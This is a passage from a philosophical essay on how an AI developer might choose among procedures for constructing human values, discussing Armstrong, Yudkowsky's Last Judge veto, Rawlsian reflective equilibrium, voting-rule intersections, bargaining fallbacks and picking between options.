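Horne therefore prefers a model based on trusteeship. We imagine that Greenie, as she is now, can survey all her ideal selves and entrust any one of them with authority over her life. As trustee, that self pursues her interests as it understands them and needn't follow her present wishes. It may seem strange to let Greenie make this choice if she is too ignorant and confused to determine her own values. Horne answers that idealization was meant to correct errors, such as mistaking petrol for gin, and that every candidate has already had these errors corrected,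 so the remaining choice is up to her. Carlsmith also leaves the choice to the actual person, and thinks that some such choices create a standard rather than conform to one.

This is probably the best version of the proposal for one person. It leaves room for mistakes about facts, and Greenie gives her approval before anything has changed her. But somebody still has to decide which selves count as ideal. If the designer leaves the novel out of the altruist's reflection, the altruist may never be able to choose or reject the egoist. Horne also acknowledges that the solution works only if the actual person would respond in a determinate way. If Greenie would choose whichever candidate she met first, the designer would be choosing for her by setting the order in which she met them.

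Greenie's freedom is also harder to defend when her choice affects other people. She might be thrilled to discover that she is an eco-terrorist, but her victims would have had no say in her choice. If the 55 people each appointed a trustee, the trustees could disagree just as the people did in their original ballots, and the developer would again have to choose between the Borda count and pairwise majority.

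## Judging results without a complete standard for outcomes

If the 55 people can't settle the choice between the Borda count and pairwise majority, the developer may have to look at the results after all. According to the fifth premise of the argument that results must select the procedure, she then presupposes a standard for results. This is obviously true in one sense, since she can't reject a result without judging it, but "a standard" could mean anything from one firm opinion to a complete theory of which outcomes are better than which. If a few firm opinions are enough, she has to assume much less than the premise seems to require.

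Judgments about results can affect her choice in three ways. She might *veto* a procedure because its result is a disaster. She might require *fit*, meaning that a procedure gives the right answers in some cases where she is already sure of them. Or she might *rank* all the possible results and choose the procedure whose result comes highest.

A developer can reject a bad result without a complete standard, which only ranking requires, just as you can refuse a mouldy peach without knowing whether pears are better than plums. Someone who could rank every possible result would hardly need a value-construction procedure, because she could give the AI her ranking. So it matters how much the developer can decide using vetoes and fit.

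### How a faithful synthesis could be a disaster

Armstrong's agenda relies on a veto over the synthesized preferences, though he questions whether a veto makes sense. The synthesis already has some protection against disasters. Suppose bad extrapolation combines someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth into a preference for killing everyone. If she also has a strong preference against killing everyone, it will pull the result away from that. Armstrong still wants to check the result, which he finds odd because the synthesis is meant to be what the person prefers. It is unclear what criteria other than her own preferences could make the result a disaster, or why the synthesis would have left out the preferences needed to judge it.

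Armstrong answers that some of our concerns don't fit the format of weighted comparisons and meta-preferences. One is the fear of a *siren world*, which is terrible but looks wonderful to us because something has optimised it to look that way. Another is the hope that we could never end up in a hellish world whose faults nobody could describe to us. A designer could turn these concerns into meta-preferences, perhaps about what a devil's advocate AI could tell us, but Armstrong thinks that would miss the point, especially while we only partly understand them.

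He also gives an example about method, using an argument that people lose little by having incoherent preferences. If the argument is sound, a synthesis can safely follow the quirks of someone's preferences more closely. The designer could add a meta-preference for following the quirks, but she actually believes the AI should follow them *if the argument is sound*, and a weighted sum of preferences is a poor tool for finding out whether it is.

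Armstrong's answer is convincing about siren worlds, where the fear is that a person's own comparisons will mislead her, so adding up more of them won't help. The answer is less convincing about ordinary disasters. If the synthesis recommends killing everyone when the person strongly opposes that, it most likely gave her opposition too little weight, in which case the veto has revealed a fault in the procedure.

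Yudkowsky would put even more of the veto inside the procedure. Critics of his proposal tend to imagine that humanity might turn out to want something horrible. He replies that the extrapolation works through the part of a person that looks at the horrible outcome and says "yuck". On this view, the AI should predict our objections and respect them before anyone has to raise them. That would be ideal if the AI predicted them correctly, but an outside check is most useful when the AI gets them wrong.

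In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong explains why he aims only to avoid disasters. Researchers who train a program to classify images can compare its answers with the right ones and adjust the method until it does well. With human preferences, he says, "There is no ideal outcome to compare with", because anyone who had one would have more or less solved the problem already. He still expects researchers to keep checking outcomes as they experiment, even without a complete standard for judging them.

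His story about compassion shows how this is possible. He imagines wanting to be more compassionate and becoming a version of himself who is, and who wants to be more compassionate still. After several rounds he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he gets rid of humans because of the damage they can do to mountains. Each version approves of the next. Most people will be certain that the last version has gone wrong, but this judgment doesn't rank the other versions. Hardly anyone could say how much an insect ought to matter or at which step he should have stopped.

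Armstrong's remedy is to tie the later versions to the first, for example by requiring the original, improved and doubly improved person all to approve of a change. This is a sensible rule about procedure, but he found it by looking at a result.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an AI's procedure worked as designed and still harmed people. The programmers could look at the extrapolated outcome before letting the AI act on it, or appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at it for them. The judge returns a single bit, so she can stop the AI but can't tell it what to do instead. If A, the plurality winner, were a catastrophe, a Last Judge could prevent it from taking effect, but her veto wouldn't show whether B, C, D or E should replace it.

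The veto gets much stronger if the judge can use it more than once. Suppose the developer tries another voting rule after each rejection. A judge who may reject four of the five options can then pick the winner through successive rejections, and the developer might as well have asked her to rank the options. To keep the veto from becoming a ranking, somebody has to limit how often she can use it or what she can reject.

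Yudkowsky himself worries that a veto would give the past too much power over the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from the America of 1800. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. He considers it guaranteed that something in a good future would horrify us too. A judge who rejects whatever horrifies her will therefore reject good futures along with bad ones.

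Some cases would be hard for any judge. Yudkowsky considers an AI that extrapolates every individual separately, including six-month-old infants. It might find no desire in an infant's mind to become a normal adult, and develop the infant into something else. The judge would have to decide whether to shut the AI down after seeing the grieving parents and reading the sophisticated moral philosophy that justifies what happened to their children. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he wouldn't answer all ten correctly.

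Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be cautious about pursuing what our very distant selves would want for reasons we can't understand, but attentive to what they would object to. If they would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This makes sense if acting wrongly is usually worse than wrongly holding back. Armstrong similarly thinks a Last Judge is most worth having when errors could do more harm than perfection could do good.

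It is probably safest to reserve the veto for outcomes like human extinction or mass torture, where the judge is very unlikely to be wrong. But a narrow veto leaves most of the choice open, and it may not be reliable even within its limits. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that such a check doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at, because nobody can reliably tell a good target from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction if an AI hit it. For example, one later version of Yudkowsky's proposal gave a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the problem went unnoticed for many years.

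### Adjusting the procedure until it fits

Rawls uses results in a more ambitious way. His theory looks procedural because its principles of justice are the ones that free and equal people would agree to in the *original position*, an imagined meeting behind the veil of ignorance. But such a meeting can be described in many ways, and Rawls says that different descriptions lead to different principles. So he needs a reason to prefer his own.

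Rawls gives two kinds of reasons. One is that the conditions of the meeting should be natural and widely accepted. For example, a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and one who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite, so it seems fair to hide this information from both. The other kind concerns results. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and Rawls treats these convictions as "provisional fixed points" that any conception of justice has to fit. We are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, so we want the principles to guide us there.

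When the principles conflict with a firm conviction, Rawls allows us either to describe the meeting differently or to decide that the conviction was mistaken. He expects that by going back and forth we will eventually find a description that is reasonable in itself and gives principles that match our revised convictions. He calls this state *reflective equilibrium* and says it may not last, because a new case or argument can upset it.

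This is an outcome test, but it doesn't need a complete standard for outcomes. If Rawls had already known the right distribution of wealth, he could have stated it without the imagined meeting. He is sure of the answers to a few questions and unsure about many others, and he trusts the procedure on the uncertain ones because it does well on those he is sure about.

Sobel suggests something similar in a footnote to his reply to Enoch. Ripstein had claimed that choosing an idealization by its results involves an independent standard. Sobel denies that it has to, though he says he lacks the space to defend this properly and won't rely on it. One could defend it by distinguishing a standard that is independent of the procedure from one that is independent of everybody's attitudes. Rawls's conviction about racial discrimination is independent of the original position, since he held it before he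 described that procedure, but it may still be just one of people's attitudes. So a developer who thinks values are constructed can test procedures against people's firm convictions without supposing that those convictions detect attitude-independent facts about value. Ripstein is right that she is using something besides the procedure, but she is only using a few convictions that she is willing to revise.

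Some philosophers want AI developers to work this way deliberately. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that constitutional AI already resembles Rawls's method, except that its written principles usually stay fixed. In reflective equilibrium, a bad enough answer could count against the principle behind it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also proposes reflective equilibrium as a model, and treats people's preferences as evidence about how an AI should behave rather than as the final standard.

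Armstrong is more suspicious of reflective equilibrium, although he uses the term slightly differently, to mean a person refining her preferences until they agree with her meta-preferences. He points out that this is very easy if the preferences are simple, so aiming for it could mean discarding much of what people care about. Rawls's version has a similar weakness, because a developer who loves the Borda count can always reach equilibrium by giving up each conviction that conflicts with it.

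### Four procedures and three firm verdicts

A small example shows how much fit can help in choosing a procedure. Three sisters have jointly inherited some money and ask an AI to choose between plans for spending it. Suppose we know how well each plan would serve each sister, on a scale from 0 to 10. The designer is considering four procedures for combining their scores: adding them up, going by the lowest score, following the majority, and adding up the square roots of the scores. The last gives extra weight to whoever is doing badly, because going from 0 to 1 counts as much as going from 4 to 9.

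Before the AI decides anything, the sisters agree on three verdicts. They are sure that two of them shouldn't ruin the third for a slight gain (case 1), and that two of them shouldn't give up a great deal so the third can have slightly more (case 2). They also prefer a plan that is better for everyone (case 3).

| Case | Plan X | Plan Y | Total | Lowest score | Majority | Square roots | Sisters' verdict |
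| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | 9, 9, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | Y | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 2 | 9, 9, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | X | Y | X | X | X |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 | X | X | X | X | X |
| 4 | 9, 9, 1 | 6, 6, 6 | X | Y | X | Y | None |

Majority fails case 1 and the lowest score fails case 2. Case 3 doesn't help the sisters choose, because every candidate passes it, and the same will be true of many verdicts people are surest about. The total and the square roots pass all three tests. The sisters have no firm view on case 4, where the total favours X by 19 to 18 and the square roots favour Y by about 7.3 to 7.

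The sisters could think harder about case 4 and add a fourth verdict. Choosing Y would rule out the total, but it would not single out the square root. Taking square roots means raising each score to the power of 0.5, and the AI could instead use any power above 0 and up to 1, where 1 gives the plain total. All these procedures pass the first three tests. Choosing Y would exclude only powers above about 0.8, and the rest will disagree about some further case. Each verdict narrows the range, but to fix one power exactly, the sisters would need a case in which they were sure that two different plans were *equally* good, and people rarely have convictions that precise.

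Steiner makes a similar point about human values in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He thinks people can agree on every everyday case and still disagree widely about utopias or strange moral dilemmas. A reader proposes in the comments that the AI should find every reasonable way of generalising from what people have said, construct cases on which these generalisations disagree, and ask people about those cases. Case 4 is a question of this kind. Steiner replies that people's answers get worse as the cases get stranger. People contradict themselves, haven't thought for long enough, and may say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. So the cases that would best separate the remaining procedures are often the ones on which people's verdicts are least trustworthy.

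### What a few verdicts add to behaviour

The sisters' problem is related to Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that a person's behaviour fits any reward function if we are free to choose the planner. They measure how badly an AI could do as a result by its regret, which is the value it loses by not acting in the best way for the person's actual reward function. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some of them is at least half of the largest regret possible.

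A couple of firm judgments help a lot here. If we are sure that people are sometimes, but not always, mistaken, we can reject the simplest absurd explanations of the smoker's behaviour, which are that nothing she does is a mistake or that everything is.

The reverse of a sensible explanation passes that test, because under it she usually acts against her own wishes and occasionally does something she likes by mistake. But it also implies that she would enjoy burning her hand, so one more judgment, that she would not, rules it out. These judgments serve as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

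People agree less about finer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. So we can easily use firm verdicts to rule out the theory that the smoker hates everything she seems to love, but we may not be able to use them to work out how much she wants to stop smoking.

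Simplicity can't replace the missing part of the standard. According to Brophy, defenders of reflective equilibrium suggest comparing rival equilibria as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. That might lead the sisters to choose the plain total over the square roots. But scientists can test whether their simple theories predict well. If there is no fact about the right way to combine the sisters' scores, a simple formula is easier to use and check, but no more likely to be correct. And when we try to explain behaviour, preferring simplicity leads back to the absurd explanations.

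### Counting a conviction twice

Testing procedures against people's convictions can count the same conviction twice, once as an input and once as a test. In the earlier example, Harriet's sadistic desire outweighed her wish to be rid of it, so the standard method kept some of the sadism. Suppose the designer now rejects every procedure that keeps any of it, because Harriet firmly says that sadism isn't one of her values. The procedure had already weighed her wish, and now the same wish also decides which procedures are admissible. This gives it more influence than counting it twice would, because even a very faint wish would be enough to rule out the sadism.

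The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a similar problem with moral theories. For example, someone's conviction that nobody should be very badly off might support a principle of justice. She might then cite a deeper theory about free will as further support. But if she believes that theory only because of the original conviction, it adds no support. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required such background theories to rest on judgments other than those that already support the principle.

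A designer can follow this advice by testing a procedure on something that isn't part of its input, much as engineers test a program on data they didn't use to train it. The sisters more or less do this, because the AI takes their scores for each plan as input and their verdicts are about how to combine scores. The test is harder to apply with Harriet, because her wish is both an attitude for the procedure to weigh and an opinion about how to weigh it.

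In a group, it also matters whose convictions the developer uses. If she uses only her own, she gets a say that nobody else has, but counting a conviction twice gives nobody an advantage over the others if all 55 people share it.

### Protecting prejudice

Many firm convictions have been terrible. Rawls could treat the injustice of racial discrimination as a fixed point in 1971, but plenty of people in 1800 were just as sure of the opposite. The usual safeguard is to rely only on *considered* judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Rawls, the person judging should be reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and not in a position to gain or lose. This excludes the slave owner, who profits from slavery, but it doesn't obviously exclude Yudkowsky's abolitionists, who could have disapproved of interracial marriage calmly and with nothing to gain.

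Further reflection might have changed their minds, especially if they had considered other principles and learned some biology, but it might not have. Critics point out that someone could start out convinced that killing at random is morally required, reason carefully, and still believe it at the end. Defenders compare this person to a scientist who won't give up creationism. His conclusions are unreasonable, but that doesn't show that something is wrong with the scientific method. This is a fair defence of reflective equilibrium as a way of doing philosophy, but it is less reassuring if the person with the conviction is programming an AI.

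Yudkowsky has a useful test for designers who trust their own convictions. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a moral mistake, asks what advice he would give them, and tries to follow it himself. He would want them to extrapolate far enough to escape their errors. If they needed a Last Judge, he would want many safeguards around it, because he wouldn't want them to learn that everyone ends up an atheist and be tempted to interfere. Anyone who agrees with this advice has a reason to use her own vetoes sparingly.

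Longer lists of tests tend to protect more prejudice. A veto on human extinction protects hardly any, while a hundred verdicts about sex, family and property would probably protect a good deal. But a shorter list excludes fewer procedures. If the sisters gave up their verdict on case 2, going by the lowest score would be a candidate again.

### What the procedure can still tell us

The sisters have firm verdicts on only three cases, so a procedure that agrees with those verdicts can still correct them on others. This answers a related complaint, that a procedure can't correct us if we only accept one that agrees with us. Suppose that in a fifth case X gives the sisters 9, 4 and 4, and Y gives them 5, 5 and 5. Two of the three do better under Y, and it treats everyone the same, so they may all lean towards it. But X has the higher total, 17 to 15, and the higher sum of square roots, 7 to about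 6.7. It also comes out ahead with every other power between 0 and 1. In case 2 the sisters agreed that large gains for two of them could outweigh a small loss for the third. The procedures extend this idea to a less comfortable case, where one sister gains a lot and two lose a little.

They might accept X and conclude that their first reaction was a mistake. Or, after thinking about it, they might be as sure of Y as they were of their other verdicts, in which case all the procedures in the family fail and they need a different one. The harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to low scores, would pass all four tests. Either way, by comparing the procedures they have learned something about how their verdicts fit together that would have been hard to see from each case alone.

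A procedure can also show that a conviction has little support. Suppose the eldest sister has always been sure that she should get slightly more than the others. No formula that treats the sisters alike will give her that, so she has to give up either equal treatment or her extra share. Faced with that choice, she may decide that her belief in the extra share was only a habit.

Whether verdicts are open to correction depends on when the sisters have to stop revising them. Rawls's fixed points are provisional, and a philosopher can return to them next year. A Last Judge's "no" is final if the programmers then abandon the project, and a verdict that decides how a powerful AI works may be very hard to take back. This is another reason to use only a few verdicts as strict tests, and to give up the less certain ones when they conflict with a well-supported procedure. This doesn't help with case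 4, where the sisters have no verdict to give up and two procedures that passed every test still recommend different plans.

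## What to do when several procedures remain

The sisters could look for more tests, but eventually somebody has to decide what to do with the remaining procedures. That person can avoid choosing one by acting only where the procedures agree or by combining them. Otherwise, they have to choose one without a decisive reason.

### Acting only on agreement

The *intersection* of several rankings puts one option above another if and only if every one of the rankings does. For the 55 people, the Borda count ranks the options D, E, C, B, A. Pairwise majority ranks them E, D, C, B, A, since each option in that list beats all the later ones. The two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs. A developer who trusts both rules equally can therefore reject A, B and C without deciding which rule is better, but she can't rank D against E.

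Plurality ranks the options A, B, C, D, E by first-choice votes. She had already excluded it because it elects an option that loses every pairwise vote. Its ranking is the reverse of pairwise majority's, so if she included it again, the procedures would not agree on the order of any two options. Including repeated elimination instead would remove less of the agreement, since it ranks the options C, A, B, D, E by how long they survive.

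| Procedures admitted | Pairs they agree on | What they agree about |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Borda count, pairwise majority | 9 of 10 | D and E above C, C above B, B above A |
| The same two and repeated elimination | 2 of 10 | C above A, C above B |
| All of these and plurality | 0 of 10 | Nothing |

Adding a procedure can never create agreement, and one unusual procedure can block every comparison the others agree on. Near-copies do no harm, though. Copeland's rule gives the same ranking as pairwise majority here, so adding it changes nothing. The approach therefore depends heavily on the tests for admitting procedures, and hardly at all on how many versions of each one the developer thinks of.

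An AI can sometimes advise the sisters without knowing which formula is right, because the remaining formulas agree. In their fifth case, every formula that had passed the first three tests favoured X, so the AI could recommend X. In the fourth case, the formulas favoured different options, so the AI would have nothing to recommend.

When there is nothing to recommend, things usually stay as they are, which can favour one side. If the group already has option C, both voting rules agree that D or E would be better. If it already has D or E, the rules don't agree on any improvement, so that option stays. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point, although neither rule gives it any weight. That is acceptable for ice cream, but if the starting point were slavery, a single admissible procedure that favoured slavery would be enough to keep it.

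### When an AI should hold back

Yudkowsky's AI also waits for agreement, but among people's extrapolated wishes rather than among procedures. It would hold back partly because of spread, the unpredictability of what someone would want, and partly because of *muddle*, or self-contradiction. Someone's wishes are muddled if she wouldn't want a banana once she had one but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one. Fred's wishes are muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty.

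Spread and muddle both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. When there is too much chaos, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

These are good reasons to stop, but the AI wouldn't learn from them about the disagreement over D and E. It would have to try both rules to discover the problem, as with the order of the altruist's two books.

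Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* distinguishes between finding no agreement on some questions and finding none on any. If people coherently want to avoid being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but want different pizza toppings, an aligned AI should protect them and not interfere with the toppings. If the procedure finds no coherent wish even to avoid being killed, its designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. By this reasoning, when adding plurality leaves the developer with no agreement at all, she should question her list of procedures before concluding that nothing can be said about the options.

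She could take this too far by changing the list until she got the amount of agreement she wanted. Arbital similarly warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define the extrapolation, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Requiring agreement can also make a bad procedure hard to replace. While writing his essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs might not belong in the initial procedure. He thought he would want compromises over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because people who can change the rules only by compromising may never be able to stop compromising. If the developer lets her AI change its procedure only when the Borda count and pairwise majority both favor the change, that requirement will remain for as long as either one favors keeping it.

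In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner advises avoiding situations where the procedures disagree. Different models of a person tend to agree about everyday life and disagree about strange circumstances. Steiner denies that any of those circumstances is a wonderful world that only the right model would recognise, as someone who believes in true values might suspect. He thinks the idea of human preferences would break down there, which is bad. He therefore wants the AI to be conservative about pushing the world into such states, even if that is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to "make renovations to the galaxy".

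A commenter on the post objects that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, since other people will keep inventing things. This is a serious objection to a rule against novelty, but testing for disagreement among the models flags fewer options. A malaria vaccine that works in a completely new way is unfamiliar, yet under nearly every model of the people at risk, they would want it. The models are more likely to disagree about a drug that lets people edit their own desires, because they differ on which desires count.

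The narrower test can also fail, because the models can agree and all be wrong. If they were all based on how people behave today, they may all miss the same thing about the new technology. The test also doesn't help when the models disagree about every option the AI has, including doing nothing.

### Averaging, drawing lots and bargaining

A developer who needs an answer every time could have each procedure score the options and choose the option with the best average. This requires a common scale, which voting rules don't provide. Suppose she scores D and E by their Borda points and by the number of pairwise contests they win. D has 136 points and three wins, while E has 134 points and four wins. If she adds the numbers, D wins by 139 to 138. If she first divides each score by the highest possible score (220 points and four wins), E wins with an average of about 0.80 to D's 0.68. If she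 averages their places in the two rankings, they tie, because each comes first once and second once.

She also has to decide how much weight to give each procedure. If she divides the scores by their maximum, D wins only if the Borda count gets more than about 96% of the weight. Including near-copies of one procedure would give it extra weight, as with the votes of Greenie's ideal selves.

People who are unsure which moral theory is true face the same trouble. EA Forum's *Moral uncertainty* describes two important problems. There seems to be no principled way to compare scores across theories, and people may be just as unsure how to combine the theories, then unsure how to settle that question, and so on without end.

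The second problem is sometimes harmless. Suppose two procedures share a scale, and the first scores a plan 0 while the second scores it 1. One way of averaging weights them equally and gives 0.5, while another gives the second procedure 60% of the weight and gives 0.6. If we aren't sure which average to use, we can apply both methods to these two results, which gives 0.55 and 0.56, and then again, which gives 0.555 and 0.556. The results converge on five-ninths without our having to decide which method is right. But the answer still depends on which two methods we started with, and the calculation requires a shared scale.

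A lottery between procedures doesn't need one. The developer could toss a coin, use the Borda count if it lands heads and pairwise majority if it lands tails, and get D or E with equal probability. Arbital accepts a coin toss in a similar case, where two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. You should first look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

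The lottery still requires a list of procedures and a probability for each. If she gives all five of the original voting rules an equal chance, every option has a 20% chance of winning, the same as if she drew the options from a hat. Drawing from a hat seemed unacceptable because it ignored what people wanted. Her lottery does respond to the ballots, because the rules would often agree if the ballots were different. But with these ballots, it would be hard to explain to the 37 people who put A last why A had the same chance as E.

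Bargaining can do better than a lottery when there are several decisions to make. Suppose the sisters are left with two formulas, the plain total and the sum of square roots. An AI can give each formula a delegate and let the delegates trade.

| Decision | Plan X | Plan Y | Total favours | Square roots favour |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| First | 9, 9, 1 | 6, 6, 6 | X, by 1 | Y, by about 0.35 |
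| Second | 10, 10, 1 | 6, 6, 6 | X, by 3 | Y, by about 0.02 |

The delegates disagree about both decisions, but the delegate for the total has more at stake in the second and the other has more at stake in the first. They can agree to choose Y in the first decision and X in the second. Each then does better, by its own formula, than it could expect from tossing a coin for each decision. The trade doesn't need a common scale because each delegate compares only its own gains and losses.

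The result of the bargaining depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if the delegates can't agree. If the fallback let the total decide everything, its delegate would get X both times without giving anything up, so it would have no reason to trade. Someone has to choose the fallback, and the delegates can't bargain over it without another fallback in place.

A bad fallback can be disastrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament of moral theories in which delegates can use much of their limited influence on the decisions that matter most to their theory. Arbital's article uses the idea to explain how a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them from a mostly indifferent majority. In Bostrom's original version, the fallback gave each delegate some chance of becoming dictator. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg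 with spotting the problem with this fallback.

Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Under the fallback, everyone else has a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of one worth −100, for an average of −0.01. They would do slightly better by accepting a future worth 0, so the 1% can demand all the resources in return for not carrying out the threat. A later version of Yudkowsky's proposal had this flaw, which went unnoticed for years. A fallback in which nothing changes would remove the threat, but it would give more bargaining power to anyone who already likes how things are.

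Delegates also need voting weights. A commenter on the Arbital article lists ways to set them when the delegates represent people. One could give equal weight to everyone now alive, to every creature whose wishes we can plausibly extrapolate, or to every human who has ever lived. A rich person might suggest weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children might want to include future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these options stands out enough to end the disagreement.

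Averaging, lotteries and bargaining are therefore also procedures that reasonable people could reject. They can still be worth using. In the sisters' case, a trade that both delegates prefer to a coin toss is an improvement for anyone who would otherwise toss a coin. But the result isn't neutral between procedures just because several of them contributed to it.

### Picking and choosing

We often settle things without a decisive reason, and nobody minds. *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, examines how we do it. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when our preferences determine which alternative we take, and we pick when we have no preference and just take one. A shopper facing a row of near-identical cans of soup picks. If she insisted on a reason, she would be stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey in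 the philosophical example that stands hungry between two equally good piles of hay.

In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew writes that picking is more common than one might expect. We can pick between options that differ, as long as we don't know how they differ or the differences don't matter to us. If the developer knew everything about D and E and still had no preference between them, she could pick one.

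But two options can be unranked without being tied. According to an abstract in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977), the journal issue that contained the paper, theorists usually start with preferences that rank only some of the options, then fill the gaps by treating people as indifferent. The abstract calls the paper a plea "not to be indifferent to indifference". Treating D and E as tied would be this kind of mistake. If a shop takes a penny off one of two equally good cans of soup, the shopper has a reason to take the cheaper can. But if the developer makes D a penny cheaper and nobody changes their ballot, the Borda count still elects D and pairwise majority still elects E, so the discount doesn't help her choose.

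*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls situations like hers hard cases, where reasons support each option but don't determine which is better. Picking in a hard case has higher stakes than picking a soup. Here, 28 people prefer E and 27 prefer D, so either way about half of them lose something they wanted, and it is natural for them to ask why.

One good answer is to pick a policy for breaking deadlocks rather than picking the winner. The shopper can decide always to take the can on the left. Pettigrew reports that Ullmann-Margalit understood the presumption of innocence similarly. It tells a court what to do when the evidence is evenly balanced, which stops judges from breaking the deadlock haphazardly or in ways that discriminate. It favours acquittal because we would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one, so there is a reason for the policy even though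 the evidence in the particular case favours neither verdict.

A developer could favour procedures that are easy to replace by default. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for starting with humanity's collective wishes rather than letting an AI serve each individual separately. A collective procedure could later hand everything over to individuals, but he thinks individuals acting separately would have no way to rewrite the whole arrangement. Ease of replacement could settle a choice between two procedures that had passed every other test, but it doesn't help with D and E, since replacing the Borda count with pairwise majority is as easy as the reverse.

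If she can't find a policy with a reason behind it, she may do better to toss a coin than to take whichever option comes to mind. Peter Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from holding a formal lottery and from acting on a hunch or a brute desire. When someone picks, a cause unrelated to reasons determines what she does. The cause hardly matters when she is choosing soup, but when she is choosing between D and E, it could be a slight liking for D that she hasn't noticed. A public coin toss would prevent that liking from affecting the result.

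Picking can also mislead an AI that learns from behaviour. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser noted that someone might make a habit of taking the left-hand can because she doesn't care which one she gets. An AI that watched the developer use the Borda count for ten years might conclude that she valued it, and build that value into its successor.

### Choices that create a standard

Deciding whether to read the novel that turns altruists into egoists is what Ullmann-Margalit calls *opting*, which, unlike picking soup, is likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that she becomes a different person. Pettigrew explains that such decisions are difficult for ordinary theories of rational choice, on which people should act on their values. The altruist's values would change if she read the novel, so she needs to know whether to use her current values or the ones she would have afterwards.

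Carlsmith considers two responses to the possibility that no single idealized self has the final say. One is to tolerate it, as we do with vague words like "bald", which we use without trouble although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. Similarly, a person's possible ideal selves might disagree about a great deal and still all be better guides than her present, ignorant self, so she could reasonably defer to any of them. This is reassuring when all of them are clearly an improvement, but the altruist can't be sure that the egoist is one.

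Carlsmith's other response is that some choices create a standard instead of trying to meet one. To show why we might need such choices, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and access to all the facts. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons no human could understand. The present Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. If there are no true values for galaxy Joe to discover, his advice doesn't settle the matter. Carlsmith thinks we can treat such a being as a possible adviser, but have to decide for ourselves how much authority to give him.

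Carlsmith makes the same point about a friend who was upset by the thought that his ideal self might be like Voldemort. The friend seemed to think he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, and the parts of himself that led to it, even if every method of idealization produced it.

This differs from picking because the person isn't indifferent. Someone choosing a career may have no right answer, but she cares deeply about which career she chooses. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. He also notices that the choice feels as though it could go wrong. If he chose the puppies, he would still hope that he hadn't made a huge mistake, which is odd if his choice sets the standard for what counts as a mistake.

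The view is more convincing about the altruist than about the developer, because the altruist commits only herself to a way of living when she decides to remain an altruist and avoid the novel. When the developer decides that the Borda count will define what the 55 people value, she commits them, and her wholehearted endorsement of the rule gives the 28 who prefer E no reason to accept it.

### Betting on convergence

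Some people argue that we should put off choosing, set our present convictions aside, and reflect for as long as possible, because reflection might lead everyone to the same answer. If it does, anyone who stuck to her convictions will have missed that answer. If it doesn't, all the results are equally good, so nobody has lost anything by waiting. On this argument, we should act as though the procedures will converge even if we doubt it.

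Lukas Gloor replies in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that only someone without convictions has nothing to lose by taking this bet. He compares moral views to mountains. If fog hides the landscape, or if you can see several mountains and don't care which one you climb, you may as well keep exploring. But if you can see several mountains and have already found yours, going back to look for a single mountain that everyone would climb would mean giving yours up.

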